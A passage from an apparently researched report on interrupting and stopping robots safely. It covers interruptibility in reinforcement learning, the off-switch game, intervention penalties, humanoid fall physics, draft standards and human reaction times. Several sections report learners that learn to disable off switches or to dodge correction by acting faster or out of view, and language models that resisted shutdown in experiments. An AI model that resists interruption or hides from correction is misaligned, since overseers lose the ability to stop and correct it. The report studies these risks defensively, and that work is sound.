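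Engineers can also check the software's confidence against its results, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend. If the arm is right in only 70 of the 100 cases where the software was 90% confident, its assertive movements are misleading people. Lowering the stated confidence would correct that, but it would also produce more requests for help, which workers may start to ignore.

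## The case for controllers with no reason to resist interruption

Pauses, spoken corrections and remote takeovers all reach the robot through software, and on some robots that software keeps learning. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry about what it learns from interruptions. A controller trained to finish tasks scores lower whenever somebody stops it. With enough practice, or enough ability to plan ahead, it may come to treat being stopped as an obstacle to work around.

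A controller that picks the action it scores highest has a reason to resist a stop only if preventing the stop scores higher than allowing it. It doesn't need to fear being switched off. Alignment researchers want designers to choose the objective and the training method so that a stop makes no difference to the scores, or so that allowing it scores higher.

### A robot that learns to stay out of the rain

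Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied the problem in reinforcement learning, where software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours whatever earns the most. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. Carrying matters more to the owner, but it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

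The person shut the robot down only to keep it dry, but the shutdowns lowered the value the robot learned to assign to carrying boxes. It has learned to avoid the place where people use its off switch, though it hasn't touched the switch itself. If it could disable the switch while losing little reward, doing so would increase its total reward, because every trip would earn 1 again.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on what it learns. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions:

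actual behaviour = θI × (imposed policy) + (1 − θI) × (robot's own policy)

I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An interruption imposes a policy, such as standing still. The learner meets the criterion if, as θ rises towards 1, its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold whichever situations trigger the interruptions and whatever behaviour they impose.

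### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, written Q(s, a). After every step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q available in the new situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action that actually came next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. When the robot steps outside, its best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning therefore values going outside at 1, however often people stop the robot there. Sarsa uses the robot's actual next action, which is carrying a box on half the trips and shutting down on the other half. The average target is 0.5, so the robot stays inside.

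The repair changes one term in Sarsa's update, so that when someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the imposed one. The robot still shuts down in the rain, but the software learns as if it had carried on. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version also meets the definition. They prove a weaker result for an idealised learner that can master any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run that learner, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system must resist being shut down.

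Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four learning algorithms in a small grid world where a supervisor might halt the agent on its way to a goal. Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa did not learn to disable the off switch. Standard Sarsa did, and so did an evolution strategy, which scores whole policies by the total reward they collect.

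One drawback of indifference is that a learner that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage it does to itself. In another grid world, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two learners that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An arm trained to be indifferent in this way might never learn to avoid overheating a joint that slips when hot.

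The result also depends on which action the software records. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning will take changes to its actions into account if the software records the action the learner chose instead of the one that took place. That would help in the whisky example, but it could cause problems in a warehouse. When a safety controller stops a cart's wheels, the learning software may record only "drive forward", followed by no movement. Q-learning would then treat the stop as a property of that stretch of aisle and might learn to route the cart around that stretch.

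### What the proof requires

A robot using Q-learning can learn the value of carrying a box in the rain only if it sometimes does so. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore requires that pressing the button sometimes has no effect during learning. The share of ineffective presses must shrink to zero, but not too quickly. One schedule that satisfies the proof could still let one press in 14 fail after a million steps. No factory could accept an emergency stop that fails this often, but failed presses in simulation would hurt nobody, so a company could train the controller there first.

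*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different fix. In its toy simulation, an agent that people interrupted during training learned to go out of its way to disable the interrupt button. With the fix, an interruption moves the agent into a virtual copy of its world, where it keeps learning and collecting reward, while a copy of the agent that can't learn operates in the real world. The learning agent therefore loses no reward when someone presses the button. To do the same in a factory, engineers would need a simulator accurate enough that the robot doesn't learn bad habits in it.

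Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can be repaired so easily, and the evolution strategy's behaviour suggests that some can't. They also leave open how a robot should prepare for a scheduled stop, such as an hour's shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. A robot that acts as if it will never be stopped might start lifting a casting a minute before the shutdown.

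### The off-switch game

Some researchers want robots to prefer staying interruptible, rather than just be indifferent to interruption. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot does better, by its own objective, if it leaves its off switch working. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, on why an ordinary objective gives a robot a reason to disable the switch: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

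In one game-theoretic model, a robot aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The payoff is zero if either of them switches it off.

Suppose a cart finds tape across its aisle. There is a 70% chance that the tape is left over from yesterday's repair, which would make driving through worth +10, and a 30% chance that the floor is still wet, which would make it worth −20. Driving through without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the cart waits for a supervisor who always decides correctly, she permits the good trips and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

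Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide whether to switch the robot off is never worse than having the robot act without waiting or switch itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot's plan might be either good or bad. When the person presses the off switch, she gives the robot information about its objective.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, she blocks some good trips and permits some bad ones:

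value of waiting = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Waiting beats acting while 7 − 13e is greater than 1, which means while e is below about 46%. She could be wrong in four cases out of ten and still be worth asking. But this tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Waiting pays if she errs less often than |
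|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If a robot's confidence is justified, ignoring a poor supervisor may be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Unjustified confidence is dangerous because, by this arithmetic, a sorting arm that is wrongly 95% sure which bin an item belongs in should overrule anyone who errs more than about one time in ten.

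Designers can't fix this by making every robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants has a stronger incentive to accept oversight but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They assumed that people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

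### When waiting has a price

The game leaves out the time spent waiting, which matters on a factory floor. If the delay reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth 7 − 13e − c. If each second subtracts 0.2, a cart that is 70% confident, with a supervisor who errs 10% of the time, should wait up to 23 seconds for her answer. A cart that is 95% confident, with a supervisor who errs 5% of the time, should wait just over two seconds. If she is watching 20 machines, she will often take longer than that. If the cart is standing in a forklift's path, even a one-second delay may outweigh the value of her answer.

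Switching off may also be harmful. For a humanoid that could fall on somebody, being off might be worth −15 instead of zero. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is then worthwhile only if the supervisor errs in fewer than 8% of cases, compared with 46% for the cart.

The game also covers only a single decision, and the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the result applies only to a robot whose objective is the person's benefit. A controller trained to maximise picks per hour scores lower when someone stops it, even if that person was right to do so.

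### Training robots on interruptions

Robot developers have good reason to let their machines learn from interruptions. When a worker takes over from an arm that keeps missing a socket, the recording contains both the mistake and a correction. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a model that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Training on its own attempts and on such corrections roughly halved its failures.

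Some methods also penalise the robot for being interrupted. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies a penalty at the moment a person takes over, on the assumption that people do so only when the software is driving badly. *RLIF* (2023) derives the reward from the expert's decision to intervene and needs no other measure of success, so the robot's only objective is, in effect, to avoid interventions.

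*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, used a much milder penalty for operator interventions. Its robot arm learned to insert pegs and route cables by adding corrections to a controller trained to imitate 20 demonstrations. The arm earned 10 points for success and lost 2 for failure. When the operator took over, it also lost up to 0.05 points for each of the three preceding actions, with the largest penalty on the last. Only the first two interventions in an attempt counted, so the intervention penalties totaled at most about 2% of the reward for success.

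With this small penalty, the arm reached 100% success on the easier peg task in eight minutes of training. Without it, the arm reached 92% after half an hour and still needed frequent help.

The penalty trains the robot to work better if people interrupt it only because it is working badly, and if it can reduce the interruptions only by working better. Both conditions probably held here. The operator intervened when a movement was likely to cause failure or damage, or to take the arm so far off task that it couldn't recover. The arm could do little except move its gripper. On the easy task, the share of time under human control fell towards zero as the success rate rose to 100%.

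The rain example breaks the first condition, because people stop the robot there for reasons unrelated to its work. Q-learning no longer protects against this if the reward includes a penalty. Suppose the robot loses p each time it goes outside and someone shuts it down. Going outside is then worth 1 − p/2, so the robot stays inside if p is above 0.8. The size of the penalty matters a lot, because a penalty of 2% of the reward, as in the peg experiment, would barely change the result.

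The second condition fails if the robot can make interventions rarer without improving its work. For example, it could reach quickly, which gives the worker less time to react, or move its arm behind a rack, where it is harder to watch. The penalty for corrections could even discourage legible motion, because legible motion gives a worker more time to correct the arm.

A robot can learn to avoid interruptions without any explicit penalty for them. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. If steps were still counted during a pause, 200 paused steps would cancel out the reward for success. Engineers can avoid this by not counting paused time.

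### Rewarding the correction instead

Other methods train the robot to copy the person's correction. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoids for shops, always gives human corrections a positive training signal.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) give corrections a bonus in *Q-OIL*. They first studied when people intervene by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot. Participants tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while, not in response to one bad action, and their corrections were often poor. Penalizing the last few actions before an intervention may therefore penalize the wrong ones.

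A bonus has the opposite risk, because if it raises the value of whatever came before the correction, the robot learns to repeat the mistakes that make people step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two sets of value estimates. The robot chooses actions using the set that includes the bonus, but the software calculates the value of each situation using the set that contains only the task reward, so the bonus can't raise the value of earlier actions. When they removed this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

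Four people then supervised simulated robots trained with six methods. The penalty-based RLIF failed to learn within the allotted practice, while the bonus method did best. On a real arm, the bonus method achieved 10–50% higher success than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort, although only one person supervised. Penalties are therefore not the only way to learn from interventions and may not be the best.

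Developers tend to count fewer interventions as progress, whichever method they use. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer interventions than an earlier method, along with 8.6% higher average success. The success figure matters because interventions can also fall if people find it harder to step in. Engineers could check for this by counting uncorrected mistakes. If those rise while interventions fall, the robot may be escaping correction.

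### Evidence from language models

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The model may simply have had conflicting instructions. Someone who tells a robot to finish its patrol and also to allow a shutdown hasn't said which comes first. Researchers at Google DeepMind offered this explanation for Palisade's earlier experiments, which involved no robots. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an AI-safety training organisation, tested it on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 runs with instructions that clearly gave shutdown priority. With only 100 runs,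 the true rate under the clearer instructions could still be as high as 3%, and other models may behave differently.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Resistance varied greatly between models and depended on how clear the instructions were, which partly supports the ambiguity explanation. But some models resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, so telling a model to allow shutdown is not enough. This doesn't settle the dispute, because an explicit instruction may still leave its priority over the task unclear.

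For a factory, why a controller resists interruption matters less than the fact that its resistance depends on how its instructions are worded. Supervisors often give conflicting orders, such as to finish loading before the lorry leaves and to stop whenever anyone asks. An emergency stop has to work even if nobody has ranked those orders correctly.

### A stop outside the software's reach

Functional-safety engineers can reply that whether a controller has a reason to resist interruption doesn't matter for a single machine if its emergency stop cuts the power through a circuit the software can't reach. Some developers of learning methods make the same provision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains software to decide when to intervene in a robot's work, but keeps a human override as an "external safety layer".

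This addresses the worry that a cart or a fixed arm will resist its emergency stop. It doesn't stop the controller from learning to avoid the places where people press the button, as the robot in the rain did without disabling anything. It also doesn't cover pauses and spoken corrections, which workers need far more often than the emergency stop.

Software that assigns work to a fleet of 50 carts can also defeat the purpose of a stop button, even if the stopped cart stays stopped. If a worker stops one cart because they want the aisle clear, software trained only to maximise deliveries may send another cart down the same aisle to finish the job.

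The reply is weakest for balancing robots such as Digit 5, which cannot sit down without their control software. If a maker let that software keep learning and penalised it for work lost while the robot was seated, the robot could gradually become slower to sit. The maker could prevent this by finalising the sitting movement before the robot enters service and excluding it from all later training.

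## Is stopping at once the safest response?

A robot that has to balance is usually still dangerous when its power is cut. Functional-safety engineers usually treat a machine without power as harmless, which is nearly always right for an arm bolted to the floor.

### Where cutting the power works

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call machines "fail-passive" if they become safe by losing power. A fixed arm is nearly fail-passive. When the relays open, its motors lose their torque and its brakes close, so it stays where it is without software, sensors or a battery.

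One exception is an arm whose gripper needs power to hold its load. If the stop cuts power, a spring-closed gripper will hold on, but a suction cup fed by an electric pump may let go. A 10 kg gearbox housing dropped from 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 metres per second.

The other exception is when an arm has already pinned someone. Stopping early makes a blow lighter, but once the arm has trapped a worker against a post, its brakes keep the pressure on her. Releasing the brakes can make things worse if the arm is pressing down from above, because its weight then rests on her until someone supports it.

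Engineers can plan for both exceptions in advance, so these are reasons to design the stop carefully, not reasons to delay it.

Robots on wheeled bases keep most of this advantage. Yuzhe Qin, a co-founder of the robot maker Dexmate, told Mint that his company's wheeled robots carry their batteries and electronics in the base and "will not fall", though whether a wheeled robot stays upright depends on its load and how hard it brakes. It starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of its centre of mass. If b is 30 cm and h is 50 cm, the limit is 5.9 m/s². If holding a heavy tote high and well forward changes b to 20 cm and h to 80 cm, the limit drops to 2.5 m/s², which a hard stop could exceed.

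### How fast a humanoid falls

A humanoid without power behaves roughly like a pencil standing on its tip, which physicists model as an inverted pendulum. Gravity pulls it over harder the further it leans. For small angles, a robot that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ has this lean after time t:

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(l/g)

Here l is the height of the centre of mass. For Digit 5, a reasonable guess is half its height, or 0.9 metres, which makes the time constant τ about 0.3 seconds. A 3° lean grows to 5° after 0.3 seconds, 11° after 0.6 and 30° after 0.9, and the robot hits the floor about a third of a second later.

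A robot can easily end up leaning 3° during a stop. Suppose Digit 5 is holding a 22.7 kg tote 40 cm in front of its centre of mass and leaning back slightly to compensate. If the gripper lets go when the power fails, the robot's centre of mass will be 6 cm behind its balance point, a lean of nearly 4°.

A heavier robot lands harder, though it falls no faster. The fall releases energy equal to the mass times g times l, or about 1.1 kilojoules for the 129 kg Digit 5. That is about eight times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg, so its fall would release about half as much energy.

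This model assumes that all the mass is at one point, the body is rigid and the feet don't slip. If the mass is spread evenly from head to foot instead, the lean takes 1.05 seconds to reach 30°. If the robot's centre of mass comes to rest 15 cm above the floor, the energy falls to about 0.95 kilojoules. Buckling knees would make the robot drop more steeply and land closer to its feet. The most important assumption is that the robot starts at rest. If its body is already moving forwards at 0.5 metres per second, a 3° lean reaches 30° in about half a second.

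The same model shows why a walking robot often can't stop without taking another step. To come to rest, it has to put its foot down about v × τ ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed. That is 15 cm at 0.5 metres per second and 45 cm at 1.5. If a pallet or somebody's foot is in that spot, the robot has to find another way to stay upright.

### Why locked joints are not a safe state

In a report from an IEEE study group on humanoids, Prather and Keller point out that a fixed arm is conventionally considered safe once every joint is braked and switched off, but a humanoid in that state isn't necessarily safe. Engineers have to assume that a humanoid with locked joints is unstable, because the brakes hold its pose but don't keep it from falling over.

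The study group also found that the alternative could create new hazards, because a moving humanoid may need to swing its arms, recoil or take a step to avoid falling before it can stand still. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid that steps on a worker's foot to avoid falling on her would break that rule, although the fall would probably have hurt her more. Prather and Keller conclude that engineers can reduce the risk from instability in a balancing robot but can't eliminate the hazards.

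The study group gives an example of how a two-legged robot could respond when somebody comes within a certain distance, but doesn't recommend it as a requirement. The robot puts both feet on the ground and holds nearly still, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The distance could equal the robot's height, adjusted for its speed and direction. For Digit 5, that means a circle of about 10 square metres that moves with the robot. This response works best with one person nearby, because a robot falling away from one worker could fall towards another on the opposite side.

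The report also suggests physical measures such as padding, a low centre of gravity, air bags and overhead gantries that catch the robot. These work even when the software fails.

### What current robots do when someone stops them

In 2025, Melonee Wise of Agility complained that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red button that stops a robot, according to Tech Briefs. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) report that Agility gave Digit a category 1 stop around the same time. With this kind of stop, the motors lose power only after the robot has halted.

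Digit has to be in a pose it can hold without power before the power is cut, or the stop will only delay its fall. A category 1 stop normally cuts the power on a timer, which could make Digit fall if it needs one more step than expected.

Ding and colleagues avoided this by leaving the power on. They built a work cell in which a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, carried small cubes between two stations along a conveyor. If someone reached through a light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless message, and its walking software brought it to a balanced standstill. The software also did this if the connection was lost. The robot could not move again until a person reset the system.

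Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop, but say that the classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. If the power stays on, the stop looks more like category 2, which the electrical standard doesn't accept as an emergency stop. That rule makes sense for an arm, which could start moving again if it kept its power, but for a robot that can fall over, it would forbid the response most likely to keep it upright.

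Four-legged robots are lower and steadier, but stopping them isn't simple either. On the RBQ, a quadruped from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, pressing the red button on the rear makes all the joints resist movement. The robot then no longer accepts commands and may sink to the floor. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to allow about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

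The control app has an emergency button too, but it cuts the power to all the motors. The legs don't lock, so the robot can then slide, roll or fall on stairs, slopes or slippery floors. Rainbow Robotics also warns against using the red button for everyday stops, because repeatedly losing controlled stability can add risk. These warnings are sensible, but they mean a worker on a ramp would have to remember what each button does, which conflicts with the principle that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop.

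The German company Neura has designed its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to fall in a less dangerous way. Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would endanger a much smaller area than a rigid fall. The energy is the same, however, so someone kneeling at the robot's feet is safer only if the joints absorb much of it on the way down. Reger was describing the intended design, not a test result.

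Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by their robots. This is weak evidence that the stops are safe, because few humanoids are in use and many of those work behind barriers.

### States from which no stop is safe

All these designs assume that the robot can still reach a stable pose when somebody stops it. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied when that is true. They define the value of a state x as the probability that a stop triggered there will succeed:

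V(x) = P(the robot reaches its final pose in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint)

In the experiments, the final pose was standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 99%. V(x) could be far below that when the robot is halfway through a fast step, with one foot in the air and a conveyor where that foot needs to land.

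Testing this on real robots would break many of them, so Sun and colleagues triggered stops in simulation and recorded which succeeded. Most ordinary states are easy to stop from and add little useful training data. The researchers therefore concentrated on states near the boundary between success and failure, where the software's predictions were worst. They trained a neural network on the results and ran it on a real G1.

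The network is mainly useful for stopping the robot before anyone presses the button. If V(x) falls below the threshold, the robot stops by itself while it still has a good chance of staying upright. A higher threshold makes falls rarer but causes more unnecessary stops. The researchers limited the network to a known task and environment, so a new pallet beside the robot's route could make the network's predictions wrong.

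*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds an option, a controlled fall, for states from which the robot can't stop. One program tries to make the robot stand still, and a second determines whether to attempt this or switch to the fall. In simulation, a G1 humanoid stopped from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, taken from recorded movements unlike those in its training. The second program wrongly approved an attempt in about 4% of the states from which stopping was impossible.

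There were still about 6,500 failures. Many of the starting states were probably harder than anything in warehouse work, so the 3.6% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often a working humanoid would fall. But unlike an arm's braking, a humanoid's stop depends on which part of a movement the button interrupts.

The functional-safety objection applies to all these controlled stops, since a fault in the balance software may be why somebody pressed the button. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. If such a robot ignores the command to stand still, cutting its power may be the least bad option left, even though it will fall.

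A balancing robot should probably begin a controlled stop at once, with a power cut as the backup. Cutting power is acceptable only if people are out of the robot's reach when it falls, which the barriers around today's humanoids ensure. Removing those barriers would require showing that the balance software is reliable enough without them, and counting component failures per hour can't show that.

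### The standards are still drafts

Existing standards give little help with balancing robots. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around. Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude balancing robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. Its stability tests consider only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base.

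The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, a supplier's account of the work, the draft then goes through wider comment and voting before final approval. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

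The draft excludes robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction, although a remotely driven humanoid falls just as hard. It also covers only the robot itself. A second part will deal with installing robots in a workplace, when someone has to decide how close people may come.

The status of a related American technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, is less clear. ANSI's overview of the R15.08 series doesn't list it. Technical reports generally offer guidance, so even if finished, it would probably not require manufacturers to prove that their robots stop safely.

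### Tests that could settle the question

When the IEEE group reported in September 2025, no standard test method specifically for humanoids had been published. A year later, a standard for testing how legged service robots move had appeared, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026). Its tests, which cover stairs, slopes and obstacles, should show which robots walk well, but those robots may still stop badly.

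Prather and Keller propose tests that come closer to showing whether a robot can stop safely. In one, the robot carries loads of different sizes and weights while testers record how often it falls. In another, testers knock the robot off balance and measure the force of the impact and the robot's final pose. In a third, they measure its stability and the forces involved while it hands something to a person. Adding a stop command at random moments would make these tests of stopping, and testers could repeat them on ramps and slippery floors. For robots that work near people, testers could place an instrumented dummy where a worker would stand.

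If a robot stops 300 times without falling, it could still fall in as many as 1% of stops. In a warehouse with 150 humanoids that each stop once a day, that rate would mean three falls every two days. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 stops without a fall. Makers would have to run most of these in simulation, then repeat a sample on real robots to check that the simulator predicts the same falls.

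The most useful tests would compare different responses from the same starting state. Testers could stop a loaded humanoid mid-step on a ramp by cutting its power, stiffening its joints, bringing it to a stand or making it sit, then publish how far the robot moved and how hard it hit a test dummy in each case.

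## Can a stop come in time?

Every stop takes time, and a stop that would leave the robot in a safe state still fails if the robot hits somebody first. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, divided a robot's stopping time into five parts: the time for the person to perceive the danger, decide what to do and move a hand, then for the controller to react and the brakes to work. A protective stop replaces the three human parts with a sensor, which is usually faster and doesn't depend on the person paying attention. But the robot keeps moving until the brakes have stopped it, and the person may be moving too.

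### How much space an automatic stop needs

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people, contains a formula for the separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stands still. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the system's reaction time plus the braking time.
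- S_r is how far the robot moves during the reaction time.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's position.

Unless the system measures how fast the person is moving, engineers normally assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk straight towards the robot. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly over 0.4 seconds, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 metres:

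S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The person's walking accounts for 0.8 metres of this. Slowing the robot still helps a lot, because a slower robot also brakes in less time, which leaves the person less time to approach. With the same brakes and margins, a robot at half the speed needs 0.78 metres, and one at 250 mm per second needs 0.56 metres.

Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, analysed this method at NIST, the US measurement and standards institute. They describe the monitoring as the job of an external observer system that engineers add to the robot's work area. Each extra centimetre of position error in that system adds one centimetre to the separation distance. Each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 26 cm, because the robot and the person both keep moving. If a camera system takes 0.3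 seconds to detect a person instead of 0.1, the distance grows from 1.3 to 1.8 metres. An engineer who can either remove 5 cm of position error or save 50 milliseconds of processing should save the time, because that shortens the distance by 13 cm.

Braking time varies as well. *Appendix C* of an Epson robot manual lists stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of full speed, payload and reach, and notes that they also depend on the robot's settings. If the robot in the example needs 0.6 seconds to brake with a full load, the distance becomes 1.7 metres. An engineer who measured the braking time with an empty gripper would set the distance about 40 cm too short.

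A large separation distance takes up floor space and causes nuisance stops, so engineers look for ways to reduce it, such as distinguishing people from other machines. If the object approaching the arm is a cart that never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, the formula gives 0.75 metres instead of 1.3. But if the software misclassifies a walking worker as a cart, the arm will start to brake when the worker is 0.55 metres too close.

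A startled worker may also jerk a hand towards the robot arm faster than the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second used to calculate the separation distance. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) used an experiment with 29 participants to estimate how often a robot startles people into involuntary movements, depending on its speed and distance. The resulting software complements the separation distance by limiting the robot's motion to keep the probability of such a movement below a chosen level.

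### How quickly people stop a robot

Most of the direct evidence on human stopping times comes from small laboratory experiments in the 1980s. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) had nine men watch a robot arm move back and forth. The men had to hit an emergency button if the arm went past its usual turning point, which it did three times in every 20 to 30 movements. When the arm moved at 15 cm per second, they took about 0.4 seconds, and it overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm per second, they took about 0.25 seconds, probably because the error was easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 cm.

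These times are probably close to the best anyone could achieve, because the men had practised, knew which error to look for, and had no other work to do.

Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, describe an earlier Japanese experiment that came closer to a real surprise. Eleven people each pressed a button that should have made a robot arm rise. The arm moved towards them instead, and they had to let go of the button to stop it. They took 0.53 seconds on average, but the researchers planned for 1.42 seconds, two standard deviations above the average, to cover slower reactions.

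Japan's industrial safety association used this result to recommend a speed of 14 cm per second for programming a robot from close up. At that speed, the arm would travel 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, and the researchers assumed that the programmer's face would be 20 to 30 cm away. Robot standards still use a limit of 25 cm per second, which Helander and Karwan called "clearly arbitrary". At that limit, the arm would travel 36 cm in the same time.

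Distraction slows people down further. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested five students and four industrial workers who had to notice unexpected robot movements while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when the other task was more demanding or the movement began at the edge of their vision. The arm also travelled further in dim light of 10 lux, but above 100 lux, more light made no difference. Beauchamp recommended that robots without an enabling switch move no faster than 17 cm per second when people are nearby.

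Someone who has decided to press a stop button can move to it quickly. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured how long 12 men took to move a hand from a touch pad to a stop button on the same handheld unit. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds and were shortest for large buttons on the front. The timer started when the hand left the pad, so these figures don't include the time spent noticing and deciding.

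For a button further away, Helander and colleagues suggest Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

reach time = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and k is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. Reaching for a 4 cm button from 60 cm away would take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If the button is on the far side of the cart, walking to it will take much longer than reaching for it.

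The table below applies these times to the robot in the earlier example, which moves at 1 metre per second. The last column is the separation distance if a second person, who hasn't noticed the robot, keeps walking towards it.

| What triggers the stop | Delay before the signal | Robot's travel until it stands still | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sensor | None beyond the 0.1 s reaction time | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
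| Prepared watcher with a hand near the button | 0.25 s | 0.55 m | 2.0 m |
| Surprised person releasing a button, average | 0.53 s | 0.8 m | 2.7 m |
| Surprised person releasing a button, slow | 1.42 s | 1.7 m | 5.0 m |
| Slow reaction followed by a 60 cm reach | 1.8 s | 2.1 m | 6.0 m |

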